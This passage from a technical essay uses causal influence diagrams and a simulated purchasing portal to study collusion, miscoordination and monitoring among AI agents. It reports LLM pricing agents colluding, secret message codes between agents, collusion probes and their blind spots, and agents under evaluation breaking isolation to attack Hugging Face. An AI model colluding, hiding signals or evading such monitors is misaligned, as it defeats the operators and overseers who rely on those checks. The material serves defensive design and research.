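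A designer could change a common cause by using a different model for the checker, or by requiring the sellers to use separate pricing services. A different model may share fewer of the purchasers' blind spots. But if the new checker receives only the order and not the request, the designer has removed an information arrow along with the common cause, and the checker may get worse.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) studies changes of this sort for learning agents that see only part of their environment, and reports theoretical and experimental support for three ways of changing a game to reduce collusion. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Mibuari and colleagues, 2022) looks at online shops, where pricing algorithms may learn to collude from their own profits alone. A shop can respond by changing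 its rules for which products and prices it promotes, and the study uses machine learning to find suitable rules. On a diagram, the new rules change how prices affect sales, and so how much a seller gains by undercutting.

The effect of a change also depends on who knows about it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where each agent chooses its rule knowing about some interventions and not others. One application is commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins. Suppose the designer makes purchaser 1 order every day. If purchaser 2 knows this, it doesn't order and the result is 1, but if it doesn't know and keeps tossing a coin, the result is still 0.5.

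Likewise, publishing past prices has no effect while the sellers' agents keep their old rule of always pricing low. It does damage only if the sellers notice the new information and adapt. A designer should therefore analyse each change twice, once with the agents' old rules and once with the rules they would choose after the change.

The second calculation may have several equilibria. Hammond and colleagues handle this by asking whether a change has a given effect in every equilibrium. Publishing prices hurts the company in only some equilibria, but that is reason enough to avoid it. A benefit should hold in every equilibrium. The board with roles doesn't guarantee a result of 1, because two purchasers that ignore the board and toss coins are also in equilibrium, so it has to come with an instruction to use the roles.

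### An experiment with fines

The company might instead let the sellers see past prices and fine them for colluding. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested fines on language-model agents in a simulated market. Two firms repeatedly chose how much of each of two goods to produce, and each good's price fell as its total output rose. The agents could not message each other, but they saw past prices, quantities, profits and market shares. In such markets, agents can collude by dividing the goods between them, so that each firm faces little competition in its own good.

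The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms tried to make a profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public market data and applied a published set of rules. The rules formed a graph in which a firm could move from good standing to a warning, then to fines, then to suspension, and could move back if its behaviour improved. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit.

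Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe):

| Condition | Average grade | Runs graded severe |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Published rules with fines | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The rules with fines lowered the average grade in all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it (3.60 versus 2.93). The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the agents didn't simply read the new rules and obey them.

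But the third condition changed the firms' information as well as their payoffs. In every round, the firms received a notice with their current status, what the program was monitoring and how they could recover. On a diagram, these notices are new information arrows. A condition with the notices and no fines would have shown how much the fines contributed.

The grade also tends to overstate success, because it is calculated from how far firms specialise in one good and dominate a market, two of the things the program fined them for. A firm could therefore improve its grade by avoiding whatever triggered the fines. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, which suggests a real change in the market, but the fines account for part of that fall.

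The experiment also tested changing the common cause by pairing models from different companies in half of the combinations. This didn't help, since the average grade without rules was about 3.2 for mixed pairs and 3.0 for same-model pairs. Past prices and quantities were enough for different models to reach similar results, so a company shouldn't expect its sellers to compete just because they use different models.

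To choose the size of a fine, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition that is sufficient to deter collusion:

$$pS\ge\Delta\pi$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, $S$ is the expected size of the penalty, and $\Delta\pi$ is what a firm gains per round from colluding. On the purchasing portal, a seller gains 2 a day when both sellers price high instead of low. If the company detects this on one day in four, the fine has to be at least 8. Hiding the past prices seems simpler, because a fine would also require a contract that allows it and a way to tell collusion from a rise in both sellers' costs.

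Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. Most of these fit the classes above. Sanctions and leniency change payoffs, monitoring adds an observer with its own information arrows, and market design can do either.

### Software for the calculations

A designer can do some of this with *PyCID*, a free Python library for building and solving influence diagrams (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021). According to the Causal Incentives project's package page, the library handles diagrams with several agents, computes their equilibria with and without randomised choices, and calculates the effects of interventions. It can also check graphs for several kinds of incentive.

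The designer still has to choose the program's input carefully. For a contract with no fixed end, the input is again a single day, with the value of future business added to each payoff. With a discount factor of 0.9, each seller gets 30 if both price high and 10 if both price low. If one undercuts the other, it gets 14 and the other gets 9. A solver will then find two equilibria without randomised rules, one with high prices and one with low prices. It won't find the scheme where the sellers take turns, because in this model undercutting always starts a price war.

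A solver that treats the purchasers' rules as separate choices will find three equilibria: two in which one particular purchaser orders, each worth 1, and one in which both toss coins, worth 0.5. Identical copies can't use the first two, but the common cause that prevents this appears only in the mechanised diagram, so the designer has to discard them. Otherwise, it would seem that the purchasers could get 1 without a board. The library's listed functions also don't include tests for the three failures, which depend on labels that the designer adds.

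### Two methods from computer security

An influence diagram shows only the paths that the designer thought to draw. Security engineers can look for others with a shared resource matrix, a method the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer described in 1983. The matrix lists everything that different parts of a system share and records which operations can read or change each item. If one party can change an item and another can read it, the item may serve as a channel between them, even if nobody intended it to.

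A version for the purchasing portal could have a column for each agent or pair of agents:

| Shared item | Purchasers | Checker | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles on the board | Read | – | Read | Read |
| Seller 1's past prices | Read | – | Change | Read |
| Seller 2's past prices | Read | – | Read | Change |
| Orders | Change | Read | – | – |
| Stock levels | Read | – | Change and read | Change and read |

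The second and third rows show the path added by putting prices on the board. The last row shows a path that the diagram left out. If the portal has a public page listing each seller's remaining stock, a seller can see from its own stock that it sold nothing yesterday and conclude that its rival undercut it. Removing the prices from the board would then not be enough. The method also covers timing, such as a page that loads more slowly while another agent is using it.

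The matrix can't show whether anyone has a reason to use a channel. It doesn't distinguish the checker's access to the orders, which the company needs, from the sellers' access to each other's prices, which the company should prevent. A designer could use the matrix to find missing arrows in step 1 and then continue with the rest of the procedure.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method made for AI agents. It starts from least privilege, the security principle that each user should have only the permissions its task requires. Parisel argues that the principle isn't enough for AI agents, because several harmless-looking sets of permissions can add up to a dangerous one.

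His method builds a graph of which agents can influence which. It draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold. First, U can write something that V can read, or the two can message each other. Second, their permissions span a large enough part of the organisation. To measure this span, the method places everything the agents can access in a tree of departments. Two items are far apart if they share only the top of the tree, and the distance increases if either is sensitive. The organisation sets the threshold for how large a span counts.

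The graph then has a test for collusion. It flags two agents if any of the following holds, where influence can pass through other agents:

- U can approve V's access to something, and U can influence V.
- U can approve V's access to something, and V can influence U.
- U can influence V, and what they can reach includes two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart.

In Parisel's illustrative example, ten agents work in a company with finance, engineering, compliance and legal departments. Five links let one agent write something that another reads, and four of these reach the threshold. The test flags two pairs. In one, an agent that passes on signing approvals can influence the agent that uses them, and in the other, an agent that requests a release can influence the agent that decides on it. Each agent in these pairs is within the example's limit on individual reach, so reviewing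 the agents one at a time would have passed them.

On the purchasing portal, this test would give nearly the opposite results to the three patterns. The checker approves the purchasers' orders, and the purchasers influence the checker by writing what it reads. This meets the second condition, so the test flags these agents if their permissions span enough of the company. But every checker has to read what it checks, so the same warning could apply to almost any monitor that can block an action.

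But the two sellers might pass. Neither approves anything for the other. On the board with prices, seller 1 writes its price and seller 2 reads it, but this creates an arrow between them only if the distance reaches the threshold. In Parisel's example, two items in the same section are at most about 0.014 apart, well below the threshold of about 0.22. If the board is all that the sellers can access inside the company, the test finds no influence between them, even though the board is the path that could cost the company 6 a day.

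The difference arises because the method is meant to find agents that could combine their access to cause a security breach. It therefore measures reach and ignores payoffs. Parisel presents it as a static screening tool whose results show where to look more closely but don't prove collusion. It is a single author's proposal and, as he acknowledges, still needs testing. It could complement the procedure here by finding dangerous combinations of permissions, which the three patterns don't cover.

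### Failures outside the three patterns

A design can pass every check for miscoordination, conflict and collusion and still fail because of a simple mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about a manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books lorries and warehouses. The last three agents all do their jobs correctly with the figure they receive.

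The same could happen on the purchasing portal if a forecasting agent writes the daily request and makes it ten times too large. The first purchaser orders the full amount and the second holds back, as they should. The sellers compete, and the checker confirms that the order matches the request. To catch the mistake, the checker needs an information arrow from something other than the request, such as a record of how many parts the company normally uses. The diagram can show that this arrow is missing only if the designer draws the company's true need as a separate node from the request.

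*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a later report for the Australian government, calls this a task verification gap, in which agents check individual steps but none checks the result against the original purpose. The report cites an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

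Identical agents can also fail together. The 2025 report gives the hypothetical example of five fraud-detection agents, all versions of one model, that miss a new kind of fraud because the model misreads a phrase. The system rates the payments as genuine with high confidence because all five agree. No agent has misled another, and none gains from the mistake. The purchasers and the checker on the portal have the same weakness. Step 3 of the procedure records it as a common cause but not as one of the three failures, so a designer has to check for correlated errors separately.

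Misunderstandings between agents are harder to draw, because an information arrow shows that one agent receives another's message but not whether it understands it. In one study that the 2026 report cites, about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from problems such as agents withholding information or not asking for clarification. The report recommends replacing free text with forms that have fixed fields. In its example, a travel-booking agent receives a vague request and assumes the wrong departure airport. With a form, the airport field would be empty, and the agent would stop and ask.

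Finally, a company can't carry out every step for agents it doesn't control. The 2026 report distinguishes systems run by a single organisation, systems where several organisations agree on shared rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. It warns that a company may wrongly put its system in the first group when a supplier is already using an agent at the other end. On the purchasing portal, the company can choose what the sellers' agents see and can replace its own checker. But it can only ask the sellers which pricing service they use, and may be unable to verify the answer.

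## Testing whether the running system matches its diagram

The design procedure assumes that the diagram contains every effect that matters. An unneeded arrow usually only adds some analysis, since the dependence it allows may be zero. Omitting an arrow is a much stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct effect of one variable on the other, whatever the numbers are. The tests for strategic relevance and open paths rely on these omissions, so an arrow left out by mistake can let a dangerous design pass.

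In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, so a diagram of the planned system would have had no arrows between them. But roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by outside researchers whom OpenAI let examine the records. A diagram of 1,200 isolated agents omits about 1.4 million possible arrows, one for each ordered pair, which is too many to test one at a time. If all the agents can use a single channel, nearly all of these omissions are wrong.

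### Forcing an agent's action

Suppose two agents each choose A or B every round, and a designer notices that they agree 90.5% of the time. The agreement could have a common cause. Both agents might see a fair coin hidden from the designer, and each might independently follow it with probability 0.95 and otherwise do the opposite. They would then agree with probability $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$. Or agent 1 might choose at random, and agent 2 might see that choice and copy it 90.5% of the time. In both cases each agent chooses A half the time and the agreement rate is the same, so the designer can't tell the two explanations apart by watching the choices, however long the record.

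An intervention can show whether the agents agree because both follow a hidden coin or because agent 2 copies agent 1. The designer sets agent 1's action with a new random coin and checks how often agent 2 still agrees. Agreement falls to 50% if agent 2 is still following the hidden coin, and stays at 90.5% if it is copying agent 1. A hundred of these rounds are enough to tell, since two unconnected agents would agree in 40 to 60 of them about 95% of the time.

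| How the agents are connected | Agreement without forcing | Agent 1 forced | Agent 2 forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the hidden coin | 90.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent 2 copies agent 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 50% |
| Agent 1 copies agent 2 | 90.5% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Agent 1 sees the coin and tells agent 2 how it landed | 90.5% | 50% | 50% |

A fall to 50% when agent 1 is forced therefore rules out a direct effect of agent 1's action on agent 2. It doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction, which needs its own test, or messages between the agents. In the last row the agents communicate every round, but the message is about the coin, so forcing agent 1's action doesn't change it. To find this channel, the designer would have to change the message.

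The test can also miss signals that are rare or whose effect depends on another variable. If agent 2 copies agent 1 in one round out of 100 and follows the coin in the rest, the agents will agree in about 50.5% of the rounds where the designer forces agent 1's action. The designer would need about 78,000 forced rounds to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50%. Or suppose that agent 2 copies agent 1 in even-numbered rounds and does the opposite in odd-numbered ones. Agent 2 then responds to agent 1 in every round, but they agree exactly half the time. Checking even and odd rounds separately would quickly reveal the pattern, but the designer would have to think of doing so.

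### Finding collusion in records of past runs

Often a designer has only records of a system and can't intervene in it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of collusion for this situation that leaves out the agents' payoffs, partly because language models may not have consistent preferences. Another reason is the Hugging Face attack, where the harm to the company mattered and it was unclear whether the agents were better off. Under this definition, a group colludes if its members have communicated, directly or indirectly, and the communication is associated with harmful actions by all of them. Observing one another's past actions counts as communication, and an outside party such as the operator decides which actions are harmful.

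Rose and colleagues also give a stronger version, which adds the condition that an agent would not have taken the harmful action if a particular communication had been removed. They prefer this version in principle but use the weaker one, because checking the stronger one requires rerunning the system without that communication, which isn't always possible.

The choice of definition matters for the two sales agents who each add needless warranties because of their own commission. Suppose they also message each other more on busy days, when they sell more of everything. Messages and warranties then rise together, so the weaker definition could count this as collusion, while the stronger one would not, because each agent would add the warranties even without the messages.

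Granger causality, which Rose and colleagues mention in a footnote, is a possible compromise. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the past values of both predict the second better than its own past values alone. Testing for this requires only records, but a hidden common cause can make the result misleading. Suppose that agent 1 acts on each toss of the hidden coin one round before agent 2 does. Agent 1's action then correctly predicts agent 2's next action 90.5% of the time and passes the Granger test, even though forcing agent 1's action would not affect agent 2's.

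### Comparing what pricing agents write with what they do

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a designer might hope to find the diagram's missing arrows there. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested how well this works for pricing agents. Nine models played a pricing game with two firms for 300 rounds, and eight of them also played with three firms. Each agent could see past prices. For the two-firm games, another language model turned the causal claims in each agent's writing, such as "my rival's price affects my demand", into a graph. Lee and Park then built a second graph from the agents' behaviour, using Granger tests and a related method, and measured how well the two graphs matched. The simulation kept costs constant and recorded everything the agents saw, so hidden common causes were less of a concern than in a real market.

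The researchers scored collusion from 0 at competitive profits to 1 at monopoly profits. With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most, at 0.98, but its graphs matched relatively poorly, at 0.68 out of 1. GPT-5's graphs matched best, at 0.94, and it still scored 0.56 for collusion. Collusion and the match were not significantly related across the nine models. With three firms, the researchers compared the rivals an agent mentioned with the rivals whose prices predicted its own. GPT-5 again had the best match, and it had the second-highest collusion score. Each model had only six runs in the three-firm version, and the scores varied a lot between runs.

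So an agent can describe accurately what it responds to and still collude, which rules out using a mismatch between the two graphs as the warning sign. But the paper's subtitle, that monitoring the agents' reasoning "cannot detect collusion", is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The Claude models wrote that they intended to cooperate and then priced accordingly, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have recognised the coordination from the models' reasoning alone.

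### Rewording a message

If two agents share a secret code, reading their messages may reveal nothing. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, instead rewords a message in the recipient's recorded prompt, keeping its meaning, and reruns the recipient's model to see how it reacts. The method does the same with an "outsider", a fresh copy of the model that gets the public history but not the recipient's private instructions or notes. If only the real recipient changes its action, the wording probably carried a code. This test intervenes on the message itself, which forcing the sender's action would not change, and it doesn't require restarting the whole system.

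The test market had three sellers and three buyers, all running on the same DeepSeek model. In the coded condition, two sellers had private instructions that a message beginning with S meant "hold your price" and one beginning with L meant "lower it". The reaction to rewording is the share of probability that moves between actions, from 0 to 1. The gap is the recipient's reaction minus the outsider's. For comparison, a language model read all the sellers' messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

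| Condition (10 markets each) | Gap | Markets flagged by the message reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 |
| Shared bonus, intentions stated openly | −0.10 | 10 |
| Shared bonus and secret code | 0.59 | 6 |

The 95% interval for the coded markets runs from 0.41 to 0.75, and no other condition's interval lies entirely above zero. When the sellers had the code and also stated an intention openly, the gap was still about 0.5, even if the stated intention contradicted the code. The message reader, by contrast, flagged markets without collusion more often than coded ones. Some of these flags may not have been pure false alarms, because sellers in the markets labelled "no collusion" talked openly about minimum prices without being told to. A reader that saw only the coded seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets in the experiment.

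The test detects private codes in the wording of messages, not collusion in general. Denamganaï proves that even an ideal version can't detect a code carried by meaning, such as mentioning the weather to mean "hold your price". It also can't detect sellers who collude without a code because their shared bonus is enough incentive. The experiment doesn't show that the test would detect agents that invent their own code or expect an audit, because the senders' messages came from a script and the pair didn't know about the test.

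### When honest coordination looks like collusion

Another approach is to look inside the models. A probe is a small classifier that detects a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, and combined the scores of all the agents in a group. They then tested the probes on a blackjack game where colluding players signalled to one another while counting cards. Their best method for each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes worked less well in settings where the agents had no instructions to collude. In one of these, only 2 of 229 colluding episodes mentioned the coordination in the transcript.

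But in the training discussions, the agents that colluded were exactly the ones told to. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) added two groups that break this pattern. Honest coordinators had extra instructions and a private channel, like the colluders, but an innocent purpose. Refusers were told to collude and declined. In each episode, three to eight copies of a Qwen model discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted.

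Probes trained using Rose and colleagues' method could barely separate colluders from honest coordinators (AUROC 0.60) and couldn't separate them from refusers (0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which looks for agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents.

In the causal graph, an instruction to collude affects the activations whether or not the agent obeys, so a probe can detect the instruction without detecting whether the agent decided to follow it. Similarly, a private channel is only one of the conditions for collusion, and agents that coordinate honestly also have one.

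A second probe, trained with refusers and honest coordinators among the innocent examples, caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote while flagging 1% of innocent groups. But when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context, its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A third probe, trained on agents that all had the same prompt and decided freely whether to join, did somewhat better, at 0.73, so the activations contain some information about the decision itself. This probe caught 45% of attempts at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

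That rate may still be too high where collusion is rare. If 100 groups out of 100,000 collude, the third probe would catch 45 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Detectors that read only the conversation have a different limit. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the colluders' preferred option before the vote, so the public messages contained nothing to find. After the vote, detection is trivial but uninformative. A rule that flags any group where someone voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990, because successful collusion by definition includes such votes.

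### What interaction records can recover

Miscoordination leaves clearer traces. Yang and colleagues turn a run's records into a Dynamic Interaction Graph. It has a node for each period when an agent was active and for each event, such as a message or a finished subtask. Arrows show which activity produced an event and which event started the next activity. The graph also records whether an agent acted on an event, postponed it, passed it on or dropped it.

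Software can search this graph, while the agents are still working, for seven patterns:

- an agent submits the final answer while work is unfinished;
- all the work is finished but nobody submits an answer;
- an event has no recipient;
- work remains but every agent is idle;
- agents keep passing on the same task;
- one agent receives results that come from unrelated tasks;
- several agents solve the same subproblem.

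When it finds one, it adds information to an event, reroutes it or creates a new one. Yang and colleagues measured error as the share of a task that agents left undone plus the share they did more than once. For six equally capable agents on a counting task, these repairs reduced the error from 0.10 to 0.02, though results without repairs varied widely across the ten runs. With twice as much work, the error fell only from 0.85 to 0.78. In a single test with 20 agents, the group produced a valid result within 70 seconds with repairs, but no result within 120 seconds without them.

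On the purchasing portal, the last pattern would reveal two purchasers handling the same request. But the graph has no payoffs, so it can't show whether two agents that worked together were serving their principal or colluding against it. It also shows only the connections that agents used in one run and the system recorded, so agents that communicated through an unrecorded channel would look unconnected, as the planned diagram assumed. And an arrow from a message to an activity shows that the message started the activity, but not whether the agent would have acted differently if the message had said something else.

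### Three ways to draw the wrong game

A diagram can have all the right connections and still show a tool as an agent, or an agent as a tool. A pricing program that always adds 20% to costs is a tool and belongs in the diagram as a chance node with a fixed table. A program that adjusts its pricing to earn more is an agent and needs a decision node. If both sellers on the portal used the fixed program, the company could publish past prices at no cost. If the company assumed the programs were fixed but they learned from their profits, it could lose up to 6 a day. If the designer instead mistook a fixed program for an agent, they would guard against threats and deals that the program can't make.

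*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) describes a way to check a diagram against the running system by experiment. It treats agents as systems that act for reasons, so an agent should change its decision rule when its actions start to have different consequences. For example, a designer could run the pricing program in a simulation where low prices earn more than before, let it adapt, and see whether its rule changes. One of the paper's algorithms uses such experiments to draw a mechanised diagram, and another uses that diagram to identify which nodes are decisions and which are payoffs.

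*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result depends on how the modeller draws the system. In one example, the algorithm finds an agent only if the diagram includes separate nodes for the decision rules and other mechanisms, although the models with and without those nodes are essentially the same. The paper also proposes replacing the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is. A designer who can't settle the question can analyse the design both ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

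Agents can also have different beliefs about the game. Suppose the portal publishes past prices and both sellers price high. The company then freezes the published figures at their last values and tells only seller 2. Seller 2 can now undercut seller 1 without being caught, so it earns 5 a day. Seller 1 still sees high prices, so it keeps its own price high and earns nothing. It won't find out until the accounts arrive at the end of the contract. The company loses 4 a day. This doesn't happen in any equilibrium of the diagram with published prices or the one without them, because a seller that understood the situation could always get at least 1 by pricing low.

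An ordinary multi-agent diagram assumes that every agent knows the diagram. Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams, from 2008, drop this assumption by giving an agent its own diagram, which may contain diagrams of what it thinks others believe. Work from 2025 on incomplete information extends multi-agent diagrams in a similar direction. To model the frozen prices, the designer would need one diagram of the real portal and another of the portal as seller 1 imagines it. The designer could test whether the false belief explains seller 1's price by rerunning the seller's recorded prompt with a notice that the figures are out of date.

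The remaining mistake is to assume that agents have learned an equilibrium. Suppose each purchaser repeats yesterday's action if exactly one of them ordered, and otherwise switches. If both order on Monday, neither orders on Tuesday, both order on Wednesday, and so on. They get 0 every day, although the worst equilibrium of their game gives them 0.5. This cycle isn't an equilibrium, because either purchaser could get 1 a day by changing its own rule while the other kept alternating. But two agents that follow this learning rule will never leave the cycle.

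Real models can be just as far from equilibrium. In Lee and Park's two-firm games, five of the six open-source models averaged profits below the competitive level, and Llama-3.1 8B had a collusion score of −2.2. A designer who assumed competitive equilibrium prices would have overestimated their profits. In a simulation, the designer can measure how much each agent would gain by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. If the gains are large, the mechanised diagram should contain the agents' actual learning rule instead of best responses.

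### Using a diagram that may be wrong

Agents can open channels that nobody drew, so a clean result from the diagram could give false reassurance. Even a wrong diagram is useful, though, because it shows which assumptions to test. If there is no path from one agent's action to another agent, then forcing the first agent's action should not change what the second does. This is more precise than saying "the agents are isolated". A designer can check it without knowing what route an effect might take, so the test can also detect effects through channels missing from the diagram.

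For the purchasing portal, the company could run these tests in a simulation before launch:

| Assumption in the diagram | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One seller's price doesn't affect the other's later prices | Set one seller's price at random | The other's later prices vary with it |
| The role labels determine which purchaser orders | Swap the labels | The same purchaser still orders |
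| The checker responds only to the content of an order | Reword the order without changing its meaning | The checker's report changes more than an outsider's |
| The sellers' programs adapt to profits | Change how price affects profit and let them adapt | Their pricing rules stay the same |

In the third test, the outsider should run on a different model from the checker. A copy of the same model would share any convention that came from training, so the gap could disappear even though the convention was in use.

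Passing a test doesn't prove that an arrow is absent, since the effect might appear only in situations the designer didn't try. The company should therefore focus its tests on the missing arrows that would cost it most if they turned out to exist. A hidden path between the sellers' prices could cost it 6 a day, while a mistake about the role labels could cost at most 1. It also has to repeat the tests after launch whenever an agent gets a new tool or a seller updates its program.
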